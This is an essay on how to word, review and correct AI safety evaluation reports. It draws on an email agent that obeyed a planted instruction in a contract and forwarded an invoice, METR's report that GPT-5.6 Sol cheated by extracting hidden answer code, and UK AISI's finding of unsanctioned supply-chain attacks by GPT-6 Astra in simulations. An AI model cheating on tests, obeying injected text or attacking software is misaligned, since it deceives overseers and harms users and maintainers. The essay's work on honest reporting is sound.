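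With these entries, the team can rewrite the draft in full:

"In a pilot with the filter off, our email agent followed an instruction in a contract and forwarded an invoice to an outsider. This happened in both runs of one scenario. We wrote 12 scenarios, and the planted text reached the agent in 10 of them. With the filter on, we observed no effect from the planted text in those 10, but only one of the attacks had worked without the filter, and we did not design any to get past it. We do not know how often such attacks would succeed. The agent needs to be fixed before anyone connects it to a real mailbox."

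The word "because" in the first sentence is stronger than the entry allows. Until the team has done the reruns, the opening should read "In a pilot with the filter off, our email agent forwarded an invoice to an outsider, as a planted instruction in a contract told it to." The slip is easy to make, since "because" is an ordinary connecting word that no list of technical terms would include.

If the agent then forwards the invoice in all five reruns with the planted text and in none without it, the team can change the entry. It can use "because" and "vulnerability" for this version with the filter off, and it records the old wording in the register. It still cannot use "attack success rate", because the reruns use the same contract.

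### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model often cheated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts, so METR had to decide how to word the result.

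| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR could have followed its standard method and published only the 11.3 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours would not have warned readers about the problem, because it leaves out uncertainty over the scoring rule, and both other estimates lie outside it. METR instead published all three and wrote that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. ("Robust" describes a measurement here and has nothing to do with resistance to attack.)

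Although METR withheld a figure, it still judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. Readers could see that METR had not based this judgement on the 11.3 hours.

Press reports conveyed this uncertainty fairly well. eWeek's headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), includes the main qualifier. R&D World gives all three figures, along with the interval that reaches 11,400 hours and METR's sentence about robustness. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, is too blunt because METR did obtain numbers, but the article quotes the same sentence.

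METR also wrote that Sol's *detected* cheating rate was higher than that of any *public* model it had evaluated *on its ReAct harness*, one particular set-up for running agents. The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, omits all three qualifiers, and each omission changes the claim. An earlier model may have cheated as often and hidden it better, and an unreleased model may have cheated more. METR believes that prompts and task wording can also influence how often a model cheats. The article does keep the qualifier on the time horizon, in a caption that gives 11 or 270 hours depending on how the cheating is counted.

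METR stated the limit on the time horizon in a separate sentence, which two of the four outlets quoted. The limits on the cheating rate were single words and a short phrase inside a longer sentence, where an editor can cut them without noticing. Four articles are too few to establish a pattern, but an author loses nothing by giving an important limit its own short sentence.

### A simulated attack

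The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put its main qualifier in the title of its 28 September 2026 post, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. "In simulations" means that the targets were part of a test, and "unsanctioned" means that the model did not have permission. The post's one-line summary repeats "in simulations" and adds that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models, so the comparison does not cover models from other developers.

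The security company Socket also wrote about UK AISI's testing of Astra. Its headline, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, includes "in Testing" but leaves out that the maintainers, the people who look after shared software, were simulated. The word "simulated" appears in a subheading. Someone who maintains a real project and reads only the headline might reasonably start looking for malicious changes.

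A wording rule can make this qualifier harder to lose by attaching it to the noun. "Astra performs supply-chain attacks in simulations" is still a complete sentence if someone cuts the last two words, whereas "Astra attacks simulated software projects" stays limited to simulations unless someone deliberately removes the adjective.

### Paraphrases, buried warnings and developers' interests

An author who is not allowed to write "robust" can make the same claim by writing that the filter "holds up under attack". Fan, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their word search misses paraphrases like this. The search can also flag strong words used in denials, so it might well flag METR's sentence that none of its figures was a robust measurement.

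The rule should apply to the claim, with the word search used only to find sentences worth checking. For each sentence in a summary, a reviewer looks for the ledger entry behind it and asks whether a reader would conclude more than the entry supports. No entry supports "holds up under attack", so the reviewer removes the phrase, whether or not it is on a list. The same check would have caught "because" in the rewritten summary. This is slower than a word search, and two people may disagree about what a sentence implies.

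Cautious wording can also hide a real warning. Suppose the email team had written "preliminary findings may suggest potential susceptibility in limited circumstances". That sentence contains no forbidden term, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the agent sent an invoice to a stranger. Neither experiment on overclaiming would detect this failure, because both looked for claims that were too strong or lacked support. A brain-scan report with no findings would have scored perfectly on the count of strong sentences. The software that Fan, Li and colleagues built can lower a claim's permitted strength but never raise it. This suits a field where exaggeration is the main worry, but in a safety report an understated warning may do more harm than an exaggerated one.

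A rule should therefore set a minimum strength for the wording as well as a maximum. Once somebody has confirmed a harmful effect, the summary must state it plainly and near the beginning, and hedge only the part that is uncertain. The email team knows that the agent forwarded the invoice but not how often other contracts would work, so "The agent may have forwarded an invoice" casts doubt on the wrong part. Some readers may still remember only the uncertainty, but they will at least have read the fact. If the effect is severe, the rule should also let the team warn people before it has finished checking, as long as it labels the warning "unconfirmed".

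The third objection is that a developer with control over what testers publish could apply wording rules selectively. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. According to METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not be approving conclusions, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But METR also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer in that position could demand hundreds of scenarios before a tester writes "vulnerable", but accept ten clean ones as proof that its product is "robust".

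The best protection is to apply the same rules to alarming and reassuring claims. An author can check this by imagining the opposite result. If two fewer successful attacks in 10 scenarios would not show that an update made an agent safer, two more do not show that it made the agent less safe. This equal treatment applies only to claims of the same kind, because giving one clean run the same weight as one confirmed failure would favour the developer.

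METR passed this test with the time horizon by declining to rely on either the modest figure of 11.3 hours or the alarming one of 270. Developers sometimes qualify their own favorable results as well. A change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI added this on 9 September, six days after publishing the card, so the first readers had a less complete account of the limits.

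Equal rules help only if the developer cannot change them after seeing the results. The team should set them before the runs and publish the ledger with the report, including the withheld wording and any exceptions. Outsiders can then check whether the team required more evidence for "vulnerable" than for "robust". The ledger still won't show which tests the developer chose not to run or which reports it never released.

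## Review before publication, and whether it works

The email team's ledger would have kept "robust" out of the summary only if somebody had compared the summary with the ledger before publication. This is one of six checks a report can go through, and each can catch errors that the others are likely to miss.

| Check | Who does it | What it could catch in the email report |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, before the runs | The team, while someone outside it keeps a dated copy | A choice between counting runs and counting scenarios that the team makes after seeing the results |
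| Raw runs | A reviewer who did not write the judge | Four false flags, and four runs without the planted text |
| Statistics | Someone who knows how the team built the scenarios | An interval for 24 independent runs, when there were only 12 scenarios |
| Title, abstract and summary | A reader who did not work on the test | "Robust", and the "because" that the ledger does not allow |
| Outside review | An evaluator with access to the logs and the product | A mail server in the real product that would block the attack |
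| Correction after release | A named person with the authority to change the report | Any of these errors, once a reader has found it |

Early checks are the hardest to make up for if they are skipped. An editor can quickly delete "robust" from a draft, but if the team didn't define success before the runs, it may have to repeat them all.

### Deciding beforehand what a result would mean

A protocol can specify in advance what the team will conclude from each possible result, as well as how it will run the evaluation. The email team might write, "If more than three of 150 documents get past the filter, we will report that it failed." Anyone with a dated copy can then check whether the team raised the limit after a fourth document got through.

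McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a similar standard for reports on chemical and biological risks. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups. Under STREAM, a developer should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

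Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three model reports, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. The reports, from spring 2025, cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By their count, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those 16 were met fully. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partly. In particular, none gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and without such conditions a developer can fit almost any score to the conclusion it already held.

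The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps do not show that anyone ignored it. Newer reports may be better. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so typical reporting was probably worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that applying it takes some subjective judgement. For most of the tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three discussed it, and they sent their verdicts to the companies for comment.

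Writing a protocol in advance does not improve a poor test. If the email team commits to its 12 scenarios beforehand, the test still covers only 12 scenarios that the team came up with itself. STREAM's first version also leaves out red teaming, so the author of an attack test has to adapt it, for example by adding the number of attempts the attacker may make.

### Checking the runs and the numbers

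The reviewer of the raw runs reads the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. If a language model did the grading, STREAM requires the report to state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. For full credit, the report must also give the level of agreement. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a fictional developer has three microbiologists regrade a random tenth of the responses (192 of 1,920), and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the model's.

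That is far better than an unchecked judge, but a correlation can miss a serious error. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, its scores correlate perfectly with the experts' scores even though every one is too high. The reviewer should therefore also ask for the average difference between the grades, or for both error rates if the labels are only "success" and "failure".

STREAM's minimum statistical requirement is a measure of uncertainty, such as an interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and a separate criterion covers the number of test items. A statistician needs both numbers to check whether the interval wrongly treats repeated runs as independent. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so someone still has to redo the calculation.

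Developers report even the same test differently. Reed and colleagues found that Google's report had labelled confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports had the human scores but no labelled intervals. Each company could have improved its report by copying what another had already done.

A reviewer also needs to know the settings behind a score. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers published results, traces each score to the exact test behind it, and flags missing information. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" to accuracy on one part of a particular version of that benchmark. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, it lacked at least one basic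 setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Some of these gaps may come from the tool's sources, which include a community database whose contributors could have left out settings that the original publications gave.

Evaluation Cards might not help a reader recognize a pilot. Reuel and colleagues include only items likely to appear in published material, and leave pilot runs and commitments made before the runs to other systems, such as preregistration. The email team's 25% could therefore look like any other score in such a database.

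### Reading the summary against the tables

Someone who did not work on the test should check the title, abstract and summary sentence by sentence, because the team knows what it meant to say and will tend to read that meaning into the text.

Abstracts often make broader claims than the results do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the evaluation. Among full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% disclose whether the researchers had reasoning switched on.

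Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and conclude in their abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads either version learns nothing about the model or its settings. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make authors report which model version they used and how they set it up. The checklist is still a draft for comment, and they want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it.

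Gringras and Salahshoor's evidence on how outdated the tested models were is less certain. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. Among the 746 papers that state when the evaluation took place, the gap was only 3.52 points. Dates for the other papers were estimated, which may exaggerate their lag, or authors who report dates may choose newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know whether any particular finding would change with a better model.

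Their own subtitle might have benefited from a summary check. They call the paper an audit of "capability misrepresentation" and explain only in a footnote that they do not mean to accuse individual researchers of bad faith. Anyone who sees just the subtitle in a list of references will miss that explanation.

A summary label can also be less precise than the result behind it. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "Medium" in its report on the model. Written persuasion had "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium, while voice stayed low. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification. A protocol does not prevent this problem, since OpenAI had set the thresholds in advance. The label errs on the side of caution here, but "low for voice, barely medium for text" would be more informative and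 is nearly as short.

Results can mislead even when nobody overstates them. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work, with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed that advice. But a reviewer could still have asked whether equal scores meant equal ability, or whether the easier version could no longer separate the two models.

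### What an outside reviewer adds

Colleagues can check a summary against the tables, but they may share the team's assumptions or its reasons for wanting a particular answer. They would also find it hard to report that the company left out an unfavourable test.

To assess an outside review, readers need to know who did it and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for this information. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Under the template, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations for all of these items. The template leaves statistics to the guidance for each type of test.

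They scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Each item received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| What the reports disclosed | Result |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | Average score of 1.25 |
| How they tested it | Average score of 1.15 |
| Their access and resources | Average score of 0.35; 7 of 20 reports gave some details |
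| Their selection, contracts or conflicts of interest | Average score of 0.15; 3 of 20 reports gave some details |
| Peer review or another quality check before publication | 4 of 20 reports stated whether it took place |

Even the three reports that gave details on selection or contracts mostly described the people who provided human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. The scores given to the reports measure only disclosure, so a report would get full marks for review if its authors explained that nobody had reviewed it, and why.

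Official guidance has the same gap. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure of how the company selected and paid the evaluators, and only two covered the evaluators' access and resources. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, covers every item in the template except access and resources. According to Samadi, the framework also warns that metrics may be oversimplified, gamed or used outside their intended setting, and recommends documenting the risk that remains after safeguards. Staufer and colleagues used an early 2025 draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, so parts of their comparison may be out of date.

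The phrase "independently reviewed" therefore needs its own wording rule. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. If they are right, no current review can rule out that a developer hid something important. Instead of "independently reviewed", an author could write, for example, "an outside evaluator read all 24 run logs but did not test the product".

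They also want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR's understanding with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol was similar but informal. A published test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such sensitive details out of the report, showing them to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report.

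*Frontier AI Auditing* has some authors who work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. Its argument for having someone else check results does not depend on that interest, though. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had a result from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Readers with only one score would not know that another evaluator might get a different one, although these differences do not show which organization was right.

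### Correcting a report after release

Readers find errors that reviewers miss, so a report should say where to send corrections. Five of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues studied offered a way for the public to give feedback or request corrections.

A true statement can also go out of date. None of the 20 reports said when its findings would stop applying, for example after further training or a change in the software around the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they apply and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The email team could write: "This result applies to version 3 of the agent with the filter off. It lapses if the company changes the model or the forwarding tool."

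A correction should also appear everywhere the original claim appeared. If the team fixes "25% attack success rate" in the full report but leaves the old wording in the press summary, most readers will never see the correction. A dated change log, like the one OpenAI added to its GPT-6 Astra report, lets people who read an earlier version see what changed.

### What medicine found about spin

Each check can plausibly catch certain errors, but that does not show that review makes published claims more accurate. The best evidence comes from medicine and is not encouraging.

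Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, studied trials that found no statistically significant difference between treatments on the main outcome. They counted it as spin if a report highlighted the treatment's benefit despite this result, or distracted readers from the result. Their search found 616 randomised trials published in December 2006 (Healio, 2012), of which 72 had a clear main outcome and a non-significant result (*Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*). More than 40% of the 72 reports had spin in at least two sections of the main text (Global Family Doctor, *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?*).

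Later surveys of trials with non-significant main results found spin in more than half of the abstracts. The share was 65 of 116 (56%) in psychiatry, according to Medical Xpress (2019), and 53 of 93 (57%) in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found it in 35 of 66 (53%). Authors have most reason to spin trials like these, so the figures do not apply to medical research as a whole. In the psychiatry sample, spin appeared in the conclusions of 49% of the abstracts but in only 2% of the titles, so a reviewer with little time should start with the conclusions.

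Spin also affects what readers believe. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a 2014 experiment in which Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial abstract with or without spin. The main result was non-significant in both versions, but clinicians who read the one with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial. Many of the clinicians had written up or worked on trials, so research experience was not enough to protect them.

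Peer reviewers often miss the problem. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the papers, and 15% of reviewers asked the authors to add spin. A reviewer who asks for a stronger conclusion may believe it makes the paper clearer.

Other evidence is more favourable to journals. HealthDay reports on a study that compared abstracts at submission and at publication. In five leading general medical journals, 72.1% of 229 abstracts improved in at least one respect, compared with 48.3% of 267 in other journals. The conclusions changed in 48% of abstracts in the leading journals and 27% in the others. But the leading journals may also attract authors who are more willing or able to revise, and the study had no comparison group of unreviewed papers, so it does not show how much of the improvement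 is due to editors.

Only a randomised trial can separate those causes. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues ran one to test an editorial intervention against spin in the conclusions of abstracts. They published their protocol, *Evaluating an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the abstract conclusion* (2019), before the results. In the title of their 2021 paper, they reported that the intervention "showed no significant effect".

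That wording is careful, because a non-significant difference does not prove that the intervention had no effect. The title of a later overview, *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*, is a little stronger, but fair if success meant demonstrating a reduction. This was one trial of one intervention, so it does not show that editors can't reduce spin at all.

An AI company should therefore not assume that an editorial step just before publication will work. The claim records and wording policies that Fan and colleagues tested on language models had better results, perhaps partly because they were applied during drafting.

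### Release dates instead of journal editors

A medical journal can refuse a paper until its authors change the conclusion, but no editor has that power over a report that a developer publishes on its own website. The report also often has to be ready when the model is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that the time evaluators need can conflict with commercial pressure to release quickly. For this reason, STREAM includes a criterion on how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

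When a team runs out of time to check a claim, it can narrow the claim rather than publish it unchecked. If nobody has read the raw runs, the report can give the number of flags and leave the rate for a later version. This works less well for a claim that the release depends on. If the company needs to know that the filter stops attacks, and nobody has had time to find out, more cautious wording does not make the release safer.

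The effect of spin on clinicians probably carries over to AI reports, which also have readers who depend on the summary. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. The medical figures on the frequency of spin are less transferable, because those researchers looked for exaggerated benefits in trials with a defined main outcome. An AI report may have no main outcome, and it can exaggerate danger as well as safety.

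### Who gains from which wording

A developer usually gains from a reassuring result and also decides what to publish. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence how others report the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A reviewer of a developer's report should therefore look hardest for what is missing, such as attacks left out of the summary or tests without safeguards. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported less about their methods than outside evaluators did. In paired reports, developers filled in 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and outside evaluators 16.6%. Both figures are low, so outside authorship does not guarantee a usable report.

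Outside evaluators have less to gain from a particular model's release, but they depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about being refused access next time. One who depends on publicity or donations may be tempted to exaggerate problems, because alarming findings attract more attention. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from picking whichever auditor will be most favourable, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

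A filter vendor gains from a high attack success rate without its product and a low one with it. It can report both rates accurately by choosing attacks that its filter handles well. The reviewer should ask who selected the attacks, whether anyone designed new ones against the filter, and how many legitimate tasks the filter blocked. A company that sells attack testing gains only from a high rate, so the reviewer should first check the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

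In the psychiatry survey, industry funding was not associated with more spin. A sample of 116 trials could miss a modest association, but this is still a reason not to check only commercial reports. Academic authors also have reasons to overstate a result. They are under pressure to produce interesting, positive findings, and a team that has spent months on a test will want it to have shown something.
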